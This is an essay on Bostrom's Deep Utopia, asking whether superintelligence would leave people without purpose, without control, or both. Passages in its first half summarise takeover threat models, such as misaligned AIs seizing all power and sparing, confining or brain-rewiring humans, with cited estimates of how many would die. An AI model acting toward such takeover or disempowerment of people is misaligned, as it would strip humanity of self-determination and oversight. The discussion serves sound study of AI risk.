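# Human effort made redundant by superintelligence: loss of purpose or loss of control?

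## The solved world and the question it raises

Many of the people who develop artificial intelligence hope for a future in which machines do all the work. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that this hope comes true and asks what human life would then be for. His book is mainly about purpose, which he treats as having something worthwhile to achieve through one's own sustained effort. But if machines do everything, including most of the thinking, people may have lost control of their world as well as their purpose. Whether they lose purpose, control, or both affects how this future compares with one in which AI takes over for its own ends and lets people live in comfort. An ordinary day might look much the same in either future, with food provided, nobody ill, and no job to do.

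Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014), dealt with how advanced AI might go wrong, including by causing human extinction. *Deep Utopia* considers a future in which the development of advanced AI goes well.

### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. Such a system would outdo the best people at science, planning, persuasion and running a government, not just at a single task such as chess.

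Such a system is aligned if its aims fit those of the people it serves, and misaligned if they do not. This leaves open which people it serves. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper about the trade-off between those two dangers, makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it takes to be powerful enough to dominate humanity. A fully aligned AGI pursues human goals by definition, even if those goals are thoughtless or malicious. Alignment alone therefore does not put people in general in control, because a few people with sole use of an aligned AI could take control of everyone else.

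A civilisation reaches technological maturity when its power over nature is close to the maximum physically possible. According to *New Book Summary*, a reader's digest of *Deep Utopia*, this could include "autopotency", people's ability to modify themselves and their inner states. Bostrom uses "solved world" for a technologically mature world whose practical problems have been solved.

People in a solved world can still want things they cannot have. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom gives the case of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds one of 210 metres, no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. But neither gets closer to the record by taking a job, because AI does every job better and more cheaply. Bostrom calls a condition in which no practical purpose requires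 human effort post-instrumental. It goes further than the end of paid work, which he calls shallow redundancy. In deep redundancy, people's effort has no practical use even in their hobbies and private projects.

### Cockaigne and the fifteen-hour week

The worry is much older than computers. Medieval peasants told of the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese, as Cuthbertson recounts in *AI and the meaning of life*, an interview with Bostrom for *The Independent*. Pieter Bruegel's unflattering 1567 painting of the place shows a clerk, a peasant and a soldier dozing on the ground, with the clerk's papers and the peasant's flail unused beside them. Bostrom remarks that plentiful food and unlimited rest would have been fantasy enough for someone who did backbreaking work from morning to night. They no longer are for people with full refrigerators,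 some of whom suffer from boredom and lack of purpose instead.

John Maynard Keynes put the worry in economic terms in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during the Depression, he predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. If there were no important wars and no important rise in population, he thought humanity might by then have solved the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, or be within sight of solving it. But he believed that people had evolved for that struggle, and that without it mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". He expected something like a general nervous breakdown, and saw early cases among the wives of the well-to-do, who no longer had to cook and mend and could find nothing more amusing to do. As a stopgap, he proposed sharing out the remaining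 work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

The leisure Keynes predicted has mostly not arrived. Bostrom estimates that people work perhaps a quarter less than they did in Keynes's time, and that they used most of the productivity gain to consume more, including many goods meant to outdo the neighbours. Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above others, and he conceded that relative needs might be insatiable. Bostrom's yacht owners have relative needs. Machines would put them out of work by outperforming them, even if their appetites had no limit.

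Keynes also thought it would remain reasonable to pursue economic goals for others after it had ceased to be reasonable for oneself. Bostrom's scenario removes that option, because in a solved world machines would be better than people at helping others too.

Keynes also had little reason to ask whether people would still be in control. In his essay, science and compound interest make people rich, and these have no aims or plans, just as a sky that rains cheese has none. A superintelligence does make plans, and makes them better than the people it provides for. So we now have to ask whether people would control the source of their abundance, as well as what they would do with it.

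### What kind of book it is, and what it assumes

*Deep Utopia* is an awkward book to extract an argument from. In his review, Matthew Hammerton (2024) describes 525 pages of fictional lectures that an older version of Bostrom gives over a week, with a chapter for each day. Students interrupt, a blackout occurs, and a dean cuts one lecture short. Three friends who have gatecrashed the course discuss it afterwards at the public baths. Handouts and allegorical readings appear between the lectures.

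Hammerton finds no central thesis that the book systematically defends, and he regrets that it lacks a conventional conclusion. Bostrom himself says that the book does not state a thesis and then argue for it, and that he is not trying to sell utopia. He hopes it will prepare whoever ends up deliberating about the future, whether in an AI laboratory, a government or a process that includes all of humanity. Anyone who sets out Bostrom's reasoning as premises and a conclusion is therefore making it tidier than it is, and may be attributing to him a claim that he was only trying out.

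He is more definite about where he starts. Bostrom asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and technology that follow. In the podcast he listed what this sets aside:

- the alignment problem, which he regards as a technical one, of getting AI to do what people want;
- the governance problem, a political effort without a clear end, part of which is to stop people from using aligned AI for war and oppression;
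- the ethics of digital minds, meaning how to treat AI systems that may themselves have moral status.

He said the book "just brackets all of that" to reach the question "What then?" He added that most effort should still go into getting there at all.

Bostrom's answer also assumes that AI is still under human control "to a reasonable degree", as Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, asked him to suppose. His account of what threatens purpose needs this assumption too, because it concerns people whose AI systems do what they ask. He says purpose is in doubt because people could achieve a very wide range of goals just by asking their AI system. Someone who wanted an activity of their own, such as a round of golf, would have to forbid themselves that shortcut.

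Bostrom assumes rather than argues that people at technological maturity would be in control, so that he can look at something else. The book therefore gives no grounds for confidence that people would keep their power, and it does not show that redundancy would make them lose it.

Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* argues that he has granted too much. It dismisses as "a fantasy" the idea of *homo sapiens* ruling a solved universe with its biology and savanna-bred desires intact. It argues that any humans who lived to see such a world would want to change, and that post-biological and artificial minds would make up most of its population. If this objection is right, it is harder to say who "people" are in the claim that people stay in control, but it does not follow that anyone took control away from them.

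### Three outcomes

Three possible outcomes of superintelligence are worth comparing from the standpoint of people now alive. The first is aligned AI, whose best case is the solved world. The second is misaligned AI that takes over for its own aims but leaves humans alive, perhaps in comfort. The third is human extinction.

AIs that had seized the world might spare people, though it is not obvious why they would. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its writer describes as low-effort and very speculative, argues for taking the possibility seriously. It defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, egregiously against their developer's intentions and without any other group of humans controlling them. If these AIs had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But even a very small motive might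 be enough to save people, because sparing them would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach.

The notes weigh this against the deaths that a takeover itself might cause and the chance that AIs would actively want to kill people. They estimate about a 25% chance of extinction given a takeover, and an expected death toll of about half the people then alive. One commenter found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which makes extinction much more likely than survival. Both sets of numbers are guesses, but even on the more pessimistic one, survival under a misaligned AI is too probable to ignore.

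Survival could also mean very different things. An AI with only a slight motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Redwood Research's notes classify some apparent survival as death, such as when the AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. The comparison with aligned AI is closest when the survivors keep their minds, their health and a pleasant planet, and lack only power.

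### Whether the loss is peculiar to misaligned AI

*Misalignment or misuse?* raises the prospect of a takeover that would disenfranchise every human being and end humanity's control over its future. On this view, a misaligned AI that fed and healed everybody would still have robbed them of self-determination, the power to decide for themselves how they live and what becomes of them.

The reply is that aligned AI would also take away people's self-determination. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that an AI can do what its users intend and still erode their capacity to choose and act, and it calls for research into how to preserve that capacity. But if dependence on something far more capable is enough to end self-determination, people would lose it whether or not the AI shared their aims.

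A related disagreement arose on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments on a post by Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which linked to a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Matthew Barnett objected that Dung's word "disempowerment" covered two futures with very different moral implications. Humans might receive less than 1% of world income but enjoy a high standard of living and generally good treatment, or they might live in perpetual poverty and oppression. Barnett considered the first future acceptable and more or less the default outcome. Dung replied that he had mainly meant oppression or extinction, but that he considered both conclusions significant.

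Barnett's description of a comfortable future, in which people receive a small share of income, leaves open whether they would still have a vote that counts and a say over the law. Two people could disagree about whether that future is acceptable simply because one assumes people would keep this political power and the other assumes they would not.

This question bears on whether to build superintelligence, and how soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs that choice for people alive today, most of whom will die within decades if nothing changes. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence leads either to a much longer life or to immediate death for everyone. The model leaves out misaligned AI that spares people. Adding that outcome requires judging how good the survivors' lives would be, and if they are healthy and comfortable, much of that judgement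 will rest on self-determination. If people would lose self-determination only under misaligned AI, the loss is a reason to spend longer on alignment. To the extent that they would lose just as much under aligned AI, the loss doesn't affect the comparison between the two, but it counts against building superintelligence at all, because without it people would keep the self-determination they have now.

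Whether the reply succeeds depends on what people lose when they are no longer needed. *Deep Utopia* gives a serious reason to think that aligned AI would take away much of their purpose. Control, the ongoing ability to make outcomes follow one's will and to change or stop what the machines are doing, is a separate matter, and Bostrom assumes from the start that his utopians have it. To use his book to support the reply, one would have to show that people whose effort is no longer useful cannot keep this ability, or that it is worth little to them once a machine judges better than they do.

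## The argument that human effort becomes redundant

Bostrom's argument begins with jobs, where discussions of automation usually stop, and extends to people's free time. In a 2024 podcast interview, The Jeff Bullas Show's *Philosophy and AI*, he described the reasoning as a journey with several stages.

Early on, AI takes over some jobs, and governments face familiar questions about retraining and unemployment insurance. Later it takes over almost all jobs, including writing poetry, composing music and directing films. A few people keep their jobs because customers want a human to do the work, as they might with craft goods or boxing matches. Everyone else has reached shallow redundancy, meaning that they have no paid work but their efforts still affect how well they garden, learn languages and bring up children.

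Bostrom thinks people could cope with losing work. According to Hammerton, his remedy is a culture of leisure that would educate people for art, sport, nature, conversation and hobbies, and Bostrom offers historical precedents for it. But he calls the problem of purpose after work "relatively superficial" compared with the problem of deep redundancy, and deep redundancy undermines the remedy. Suppose a woman gives up work and decides to get fit and learn the mathematics she missed at school. At technological maturity, AI would let her be fit without exercising and know the mathematics without studying, so the hobbies meant to replace her job would no longer require effort either.

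### Four cases

To show how far deep redundancy would reach, Bostrom goes through the activities that fill people's lives and, for each one, looks for a shortcut to the same outcome. He expects to find one in a large majority of cases.

People shop to find things that suit them, which takes effort because they don't know everything on sale, how well a coat will wear, or sometimes what they would like. EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work*, another interview with Bostrom, raises the question of whether anyone would bother to shop if an algorithm got better results. A system that knew a woman's taste and had examined every coat in the world could pick or design one for her, and she would like it better than anything she could have found in an afternoon in town. She might still enjoy shopping, but she would not need to do it to get a good coat.

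People who do not enjoy exercise do it for health, strength and looks. Bostrom told The Jeff Bullas Show that a pill could have the same physiological effects as an hour on the cross-trainer. The book also describes hypothetical nanobots, microscopic robots that would condition the body during sleep.

Learning is harder to replace. A student reads, practises and makes mistakes to gain knowledge or a skill, and the shortcut would be to put it straight into her brain. In an interview with Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom described what this would involve. A machine would have to read the current configuration of perhaps trillions of synapses, the connections between brain cells, and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out how to change them to add the new knowledge without damaging what was already there or altering the person's character too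 much, and finally make all the changes physically. He thinks this would take mature superintelligence, and that until then the best way to change what is in one's head is to read, think, talk and meditate. Editing people would be easier if they had become software.

So deep redundancy could arrive in stages. A fitness pill might be on sale long before anyone could have mathematical knowledge installed in their brain, so a person could spend much of a lifetime with no practical reason to exercise but still have a very good reason to study.

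Parenting is the most uncomfortable of the cases. Much of what parents do, such as feeding, teaching, comforting and protecting, is for the child's sake. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes the proposed replacement as an emotionally responsive AI nanny, "flawed in all the right ways". If the nanny is better for the child than the parent is, the child is worse off when the parent does the work instead. Bostrom writes, in a passage that Cuthbertson quotes, that at technological maturity you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

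Someone who goes to the gym instead of taking the fitness pill wastes an hour of her own time, but a father who dismisses the nanny gives his child worse care because he wants to be useful. He has a moral reason to keep the nanny, and would need a competing reason to do the work himself. Bostrom suggested one when he told Bi that a robot indistinguishable from the original parent, and better at the tasks, would still not continue that parent's relationship with the child, which may have value in itself. But a parent who stays for that reason is no longer staying because the child would otherwise go without good care. Nor could parenting fill a life of thousands of years unless people kept having children.

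The same reasoning extends to friends. Spencer Greenberg told Bostrom on Clearer Thinking about a friend who still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but who didn't feel that way about all her friends. Bostrom replied that if AI became the better companion, people would lose one more way to be of practical help to each other.

Bostrom compares practical necessities, such as earning money for the rent and brushing our teeth to keep them healthy, to an exoskeleton, the hard outer casing that holds an insect's soft parts together and gives it a shape. Such necessities have shaped every human life so far, and he asks whether people without them would become "contented pleasure blobs" or whether something else would give structure to their lives. Deep redundancy might therefore be worse than the sum of the cases. Somebody who no longer needs to exercise can arrange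 her day around her other obligations, but if she no longer needs to do anything, she has to find some other reason to get up at one time rather than another.

### The argument in three premises

The cases share a pattern that Bostrom does not set out formally. The wording of the following reconstruction and its division into premises are not his.

1. For nearly any result a person wants, AI can bring it about at least as well and as cheaply as the person can.
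2. A person's effort has instrumental point only if it makes the result likelier, better or cheaper.
3. The AI is available to the person and will act on request.

Therefore, for nearly any result a person wants, the person's own effort has no instrumental point.

The comparison in (2) is between making the effort and asking the AI, not between making the effort and doing nothing. In a solved world, someone who lifted weights would still end up stronger than someone who lay on the sofa, but lifting would lack instrumental point because a pill would build the same muscle. Bostrom describes the worry in the same way, saying that effort risks seeming pointless if it only gets you where you could have got by pressing a button. People in the post-instrumental condition could therefore still be good at things, but their skill would no longer give them any practical advantage over asking the AI.

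Premise (1), about what AI can do, is easily confused with (3), about what it will do and for whom. The argument works only if AI is obedient as well as capable, because a superintelligence that could cure a man's cancer but will not do so has not made his doctors redundant.

In principle, people could reach much the same condition without advanced AI. Bostrom said on Clearer Thinking that programmers with unlimited time could write separate software for each intellectual task in the economy. Ordinary software has no aims of its own, so (3) would then depend only on owning a copy. Bostrom thinks AI is the realistic route, because building one system that can learn every task is far easier than writing a program for each. People would then have to rely on a system that makes plans, unlike ordinary software.

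### Whether the world would be solved

Premise (1) is limited to "nearly" any result because some results require a particular person to have done the work, such as a child's drawing for a parent. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) raises a broader challenge in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*. He thinks competition would keep the world far from solved.

Schwitzgebel begins with two things that technology cannot give everyone: positional goods, such as first place in a contest, and control over other people, which only a despot can have in full. Bostrom discusses both, but Schwitzgebel thinks he underplays them, and adds an argument from evolution. Evolution needs only differences in rates of reproduction and heritable traits that influence them. The first AI that can copy itself and hold its descendants to a stable design will start a lineage. If its copies multiply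 faster than they disappear, their number will grow exponentially, and when there are several lineages, they will compete. Even those with no interest in reproducing will have to compete with these lineages for resources.

Resources would run short however good the technology was. Schwitzgebel imagines descendants who can use 99.99% of the energy in a region that expands at 99.99% of the speed of light. The region's volume grows roughly as the cube of time, so exponentially growing demand would eventually exceed its resources. A superintelligence that wanted to turn a mountain into candy would have to compete with ten thousand others that had different plans for it. Schwitzgebel does not predict that the competition would be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation, but he concludes that there would be plenty of difficult and important things to strive for.

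That may be true for the superintelligences, but it does not follow that human effort would be useful. Premise (1) requires only that AI do at least as well as people would at getting what they want, even if it can't get them everything. If a woman's rivals for the mountain have superintelligent help, her best chance is to have it too, and negotiating in person would probably weaken her side. Bostrom's yacht owners are in the same position. Schwitzgebel's objection would apply to people who enhanced themselves enough to compete with the AIs, since their effort would be useful again, but it does not refute (1) for people with roughly their present abilities.

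His argument is more damaging to (3). If lineages of AIs are filling the available space and competing for its resources, people need some reason to expect that they will keep a share and that the AIs will keep doing what they ask. One possible reason is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could limit reproduction and settle disputes. On The Jeff Bullas Show, he guessed that AI would make a singleton more probable, though by no means certain. But he defines the term broadly enough to cover a world government, a dictator and an AI that has taken over everything, so a singleton might stop the competition without leaving people in charge. Schwitzgebel guesses that futures without reproductive competition would be unstable, because a single lineage that began to multiply would restart it.

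### Comparative advantage

Economists have a different reason to doubt (1). A weaker producer can be worth employing even if a stronger one is better at everything, because the stronger producer's time is limited. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human-level AI would face the same kind of constraint. It compares such AI to highly skilled people, who could outperform others on an assembly line but could not teach at a university while they worked there.

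Suppose that an AI and a person can each make medical diagnoses or draw up garden plans, at these rates:

| | Diagnoses per hour | Garden plans per hour | Cost of one plan, in diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is a hundred times better than the person at diagnosis and ten times better at planning gardens. But planning a garden takes the AI six minutes, in which it could have made ten diagnoses, while the person gives up only one diagnosis to plan the same garden. The AI's owner therefore gains by paying the person anything less than the value of ten diagnoses to plan it, and the person gains from any payment worth more than one. So the person has a job despite being worse at both tasks.

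The example assumes that there is only one AI and that its hours are scarce. Suppose instead that anybody can run another copy for a dollar an hour. The person's hour of work saves six minutes of AI time, which costs ten cents, so no customer will pay more than ten cents for it. A person who needs two dollars for every hour worked to cover food and housing cannot live on that wage. Comparative advantage still guarantees that somebody would pay something for the work, but not that the pay would be enough to live on.

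Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a general version of this limit. In his model of an economy with artificial general intelligence, computing power can do all economically valuable work, though people may keep some of the work that is not essential to growth. Wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. That value can be more than ten cents, because it depends on how much computing power the person's work requires and how much the same computing power could earn elsewhere. Average wages in the model end up higher than they were before AGI, even as labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, acknowledges that average wages rose through two centuries of automation but argues that AGI could break this pattern.

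Horses show the risk of relying on the principle of comparative advantage alone. People still keep some horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay above any particular level. If there are too few jobs or they pay too little, people will need an income from some source other than work.

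Who keeps a job may also depend on which abilities AI acquires. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models people and AIs who form firms and compete in two markets. In one version, all fourteen human workers stay employed after AI firms enter, though the competition can lower their wages. When the AIs become better at coordination, human specialists keep their place in a niche market through comparative advantage, but some human coordinators lose their jobs because the AIs no longer need anyone to coordinate them. The model includes AIs with fairly modest skills, so it is a better guide to the approach to superintelligence than to a solved world.

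Human errors further weaken the case for employing people. Suppose that, in the garden plan example, the AI needs one minute to check the person's work, and one plan in ten contains a fault that takes the AI an hour to fix. Each plan then requires an average of seven minutes of the AI's time, one for checking and six for repairs. The person's help saves only six minutes, so the customer would do better to refuse it even if it were free. The standard example of comparative advantage leaves out checking and repairs because it assumes that a garden plan is equally good whoever draws it up.

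How much this matters depends on the task, since a mistake in surgery can do far more harm than a mistake in picking blackberries. So comparative advantage probably leaves some exceptions to (1), mostly where mistakes do little harm and the person would be happy to do the work anyway. A keen gardener who draws up plans for fun might save her neighbour ten cents. Her effort would then have an instrumental point, but a very small one that seems unlikely to give anybody a purpose in life. The argument should therefore conclude that effort would have little or no instrumental point, rather than none.

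The principle gives people even less reason to pursue private projects. A woman who exercises instead of taking the pill saves only the cost of making the pill. She has no practical reason to go to the gym unless that amount is more than her hour is worth to her.

### Effort for its own sake

She may still want to go, and premise (2) is consistent with that. It says only that effort has no instrumental point, which leaves open whether effort can be worth making for its own sake. *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of Everest. A climber in a solved world could ask to be teleported to the summit, but climbers today could already hire a helicopter, and they regard that as cheating because they want to climb the mountain themselves.

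It is less clear how much of ordinary life is like this. According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom finds that many activities people regard as intrinsically valuable have a large instrumental component, and lose their appeal without it. A man who says he loves cooking for his family might discover, once they no longer need him to cook, that he loved it partly because they would otherwise have eaten badly. He could not easily have discovered this earlier, because both reasons had always been present.

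The argument also applies to things people do for enjoyment. Enjoyment is a result, and at technological maturity AI could produce it directly. Bostrom describes someone who climbs a mountain, with sore feet, for the satisfaction of seeing the view from the top. If the satisfaction is all she wants, a drug or direct brain stimulation could supply it without the climb. He calls a world in which people can reshape their own minds and bodies in this way a plastic utopia. The only effort that would not become redundant is effort people want to make regardless of the feeling it produces.

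Even some of that might lose its appeal. Astral Codex Ten imagines that science understands weightlifting so fully that a computer can predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much he will lift a year from now. He would still have to do the lifting, but the sport is exciting partly because nobody knows in advance who will be good at it, and that uncertainty would be gone. The example suggests that the value people now find in effort may depend on conditions that superintelligence would change, though it does not show that effort would lack value in a solved world.

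### Whether the AI would do as people ask

Premise (3) can fail in ordinary ways. If a government reserved the fitness pill for its officials, everyone else would still have a practical reason to exercise. Redundancy in Bostrom's sense requires that people have access to the machines. Such redundancy still leaves people the task of deciding what to ask for, which can take effort.

The more serious doubt is how long the AI would keep obeying. The economist Robin Hanson reads the book as asking how people much like its author would choose to spend an immensely long life if they were free from threats, enormously rich and permanently obeyed by highly capable AI. He doubts that they would stay rich, safe and in command of the AI for long. He would rather know what the more capable creatures in that future would do.

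Hanson also doubts that the people in charge would have values like Bostrom's. Cultures change a great deal in a few centuries, and he notes that Bostrom says little about honour or having countless descendants, both of which mattered enormously to many people in the past. This problem could arise without any loss of control, because people's descendants could fully control their machines and still use them for purposes that people today would find strange or repellent.

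Hanson states his doubt about control more than he argues for it, and it does not refute Bostrom, who only assumes control. But it does show how demanding that assumption is. Premise (1) becomes more plausible as AI improves, and for some activities it may hold only very late. Bostrom himself says that installing mathematics in a brain would take a mature superintelligence. If Hanson is right, premise (3) becomes less plausible over the same period, because people would have to keep control of systems increasingly more capable than they are. Deep redundancy as Bostrom describes it needs both premises to be true at once. People would have to stay in control until AI could do nearly everything better than they could, and then for as long as the solved world lasted. If they lost control earlier, whether their own effort was still useful would depend on what the AI did for them and what it let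 them do.

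## What people lose when nothing needs them to do it

Even if the AI keeps obeying and people's effort has little or no instrumental point, they could still build walls, cook dinners and bring up children, and their walls would stand up as well as walls do now. They would lose something narrower than the ability to accomplish things.

### The rescuer and the lifeguard

A woman on a beach sees a swimmer in trouble, runs into the sea and pulls him out. She later learns that a lifeguard, who swims faster than she does, was standing a few yards behind her and would have gone in if she had not.

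She caused the rescue, since she swam out and brought the man back while the lifeguard did nothing. But she made no difference to whether he lived, because he would have lived anyway. If anything, he spent longer in the water than he had to.

Whether someone who swims out to rescue a drowning person has achieved something depends on how hard the swim was. *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?* (Dietz, 2023) borrows the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account of achievement as a difficult process that somebody carries out competently and that ends in some product or goal. The goal need not be valuable. Bradford counts climbing Everest, though she sees no value in standing on top of a mountain, and she would count a daring and clever heist. So a rescue through heavy surf is an achievement whether or not a lifeguard is watching. A bystander who shouts "Over there!" to a lifeguard facing the wrong way may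 save a life without achieving much, because shouting is easy.

Dietz calls an achievement a contribution if it also leaves the world better than it would otherwise have been, and he thinks contributions matter especially to how well a person's life goes. He imagines an entrepreneur whose yogurt has become very popular. She realises one night that if she had never gone into business, her customers would be eating some other yogurt and be no worse off. Dietz finds her doubts about her career sensible, even though it was a success.

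He also gives a mythical version of the lifeguard example. The gods tell Sisyphus that the next time he gets his boulder to the top of the hill, it will stay there and they will use it to build a temple. But they have also sent Heracles, who could easily push the boulder up. Sisyphus can ignore him and do the work himself, but he can't even claim to have saved Heracles much trouble.

Deep redundancy would put people in this position in nearly everything they do. They could still cause good results and do difficult things well, but they would hardly ever make a difference. Hardly anything worthwhile would then call for their own effort, and purpose requires that something does. The woman on the beach mistakenly believed that the swimmer's danger called for her effort. People in a solved world would know in advance that their effort wasn't needed, which would give them a reason not to make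 it.

Most people are arguably replaceable already, but only because other people are ready to do their jobs. A student who gets into medical school usually takes the place of someone who would have made about as good a doctor, and few doctors seem to despair over it. A doctor can still take comfort in belonging to a group whose work is needed, since patients would die if all doctors stopped working. In a solved world she would lose that comfort, because patients would do at least as well without any human doctors.

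Dietz describes two other ways people could run out of contributions to make, and a solved world might have both. Things might already be too good to improve, as when Sisyphus becomes Zeus's gardener and finds no weeds to dig up or bare ground to plant. Or people might arrive too late, like Alexander the Great, who supposedly wept because he had no more worlds to conquer. Getting rid of the machines would bring back the work of keeping everyone fed, but not the work of discovering laws of physics that are already known.

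### What counts as producing value

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. In Hammerton's account of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom accepts that life in a solved world would lack this, because people whose effort is entirely redundant cannot produce value.

That concession depends on what "produce" means. If causing a good result is enough, the woman on the beach produced value, and so does a father in a solved world who cooks his family a good dinner, even though the machine would have cooked a better one. They fail the requirement only if producing value means leaving the world better than it would have been without them. The stricter reading has some appeal, because it is odd to credit the father with adding value when his dinner replaced a better one. But the looser reading isn't absurd either, since the swimmer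 will thank the woman and would be right to do so.

In reply to Metz, Bostrom asks why a meaningful life must produce value, when a person can also be directed towards the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good things around her. He argues that utopia would offer better opportunities for this than the present world does. Hammerton considers this a plausible theory of meaning but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals. Agatonović (2025) rejects this approach, arguing that meaning and value in human life are intrinsically tied to work.

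Even if Bostrom is right about meaning, people would still have lost purpose. Someone who loves the good around her may be leading a meaningful life, but she lacks purpose if nothing in that life requires her effort.

### When the person is part of the result

A drowning swimmer wants to get out of the water and does not care who pulls him out. But a few things, such as a child's drawing, still need a particular person to make them, because who makes them is part of what people want.

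Games are the clearest example. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits has Aesop's idle grasshopper defend a life of play, and defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get her ball into the hole most efficiently by carrying it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because without them she couldn't play golf. If a robot dropped a ball into each of the eighteen holes for her, she still would not have played a round.

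Bostrom's artificial purpose has the same structure. He explained on Clearer Thinking that utopians could set themselves arbitrary goals that include limits on how they may be achieved, so that asking the AI to do it would not count as success. The AI could still help by designing the challenges, which might be much harder and more absorbing than golf for people with enhanced minds and bodies.

Suits imagined a utopia in which technology had made every instrumental activity unnecessary, so people could continue their old occupations only as a kind of game. One character, Skepticus, objects that people like to build houses or do scientific research "to some purpose, you know, not just for the hell of it". Another character, the Grasshopper, regards play as the ideal of existence because it is what remains when nothing needs doing. Yet he suspects that many people would doubt their lives were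 worth living if they discovered that their work was only a game.

Bostrom takes the same worry seriously, since no one really needs a golf ball to go into the hole, and some people will want purposes they did not simply make up. He finds such purposes in what he calls sociocultural entanglement, the ties of affection, custom and community that give people reasons to do things themselves. In his schematic example, A cares about B and wants B's preferences satisfied, and B would like A to do something without help. A now has a real reason to do it himself, because nothing else will give B what B wants.

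Cuthbertson gives a more familiar example, a gift that someone makes by hand to express a feeling for the recipient. Greenberg, the podcast's host, suggested a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple could reasonably feel let down by a friend who had put no thought into it. A man who has promised to visit a friend every Sunday doesn't keep his promise by sending a robot, even if the robot is better company. Similarly, a congregation that has robots perform its rites doesn't keep up the tradition, at least if the tradition requires its members to take part. Scott Alexander, who reviewed *Deep Utopia* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, adds the example of a dead grandmother who had worked hard all her life and wanted her descendants to remember her. Only they can grant that last request, even if a machine stores every detail of her life.

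In all of these cases, the person's effort is not only difficult but also makes a difference. The friend who writes the speech is like a rescuer with no lifeguard ready to take over. So even by Dietz's demanding standard, people in a solved world would not lose all purpose.

It is hard to judge how incomplete this is. Bostrom suspects that there are many reasons of this sort, which he calls quiet values. He thinks people overlook them now because pain, injustice and the rent take up their attention, and he compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but visible only after dark. They include honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape, and in both cases it matters who did a thing and how. But purpose requires sustained effort, and writing a wedding speech takes only an evening. Traditions seem more promising, since a monk or a master potter can spend a lifetime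 on one.

These purposes also last only as long as people care who does things. Bostrom himself wonders whether a generation that grows up with AI companions might see the preference for human company as an older generation's hang-up. If people stopped caring who wrote the speech, the friend would no longer be needed to write it.

### Contrived needs and predictable sport

Alexander's *Book Review* treats Bostrom's proposals as answers to people with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating. People who only want to avoid artificial bliss can appreciate great art, and those who want drama and the possibility of failure can take up sport. For people who insist on making a positive difference, Alexander thinks the solutions become "a little gimmicky". In his version of the A and B case, A pledges to be sad unless B climbs Everest, and uses technology to make himself sad if he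 can't manage it unaided. B must then climb the mountain to rescue A from misery. A agrees to this because he makes a positive difference himself by giving B a purpose.

Dietz's paper gives a reason to think the scheme is flawed as well as silly. Suppose Athena, for Sisyphus's sake, asks Heracles to leave. The boulder will now stay at the bottom unless Sisyphus pushes it, so his labour makes a difference. Dietz still finds her request futile, because the temple gets built whether Heracles stays or goes. Dietz therefore proposes that we judge how much contributions add to the value of the world by the difference everybody's actions make together. Together, Athena's request and Sisyphus's labour add nothing. The same is true of A's pledge and B's climb, which leave A as cheerful as he would have been without them.

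Dietz admits that the proposal is ambitious and rough. Under it, Sisyphus still makes a difference in his own life once Athena has sent Heracles away, so B might still gain something from the climb. But the proposal helps explain why the grandmother's request seems so much better than the pledge. She wanted to be remembered whether or not her grandson needed something to do, and if he ignores her wish, it goes unfulfilled.

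Alexander worries that weightlifting would become predictable, but this is less of a problem for team games, because a game is still worth watching when a forecast gives the Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning. He sees a worse problem if athletes have robot bodies, since the richest player could buy the best body and win. Any league that wanted a fair contest would have to define what counts as an unfair advantage and enforce that rule, and sporting "talent" would eventually consist mostly of arguing about the rules.

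This is a good objection to sport as a spectacle. It is weaker against sport as achievement, because Bradford's account requires difficulty and competence but not suspense. For example, a climber whose computer predicts that she will reach the summit at ten past three still has to climb for nine hours.

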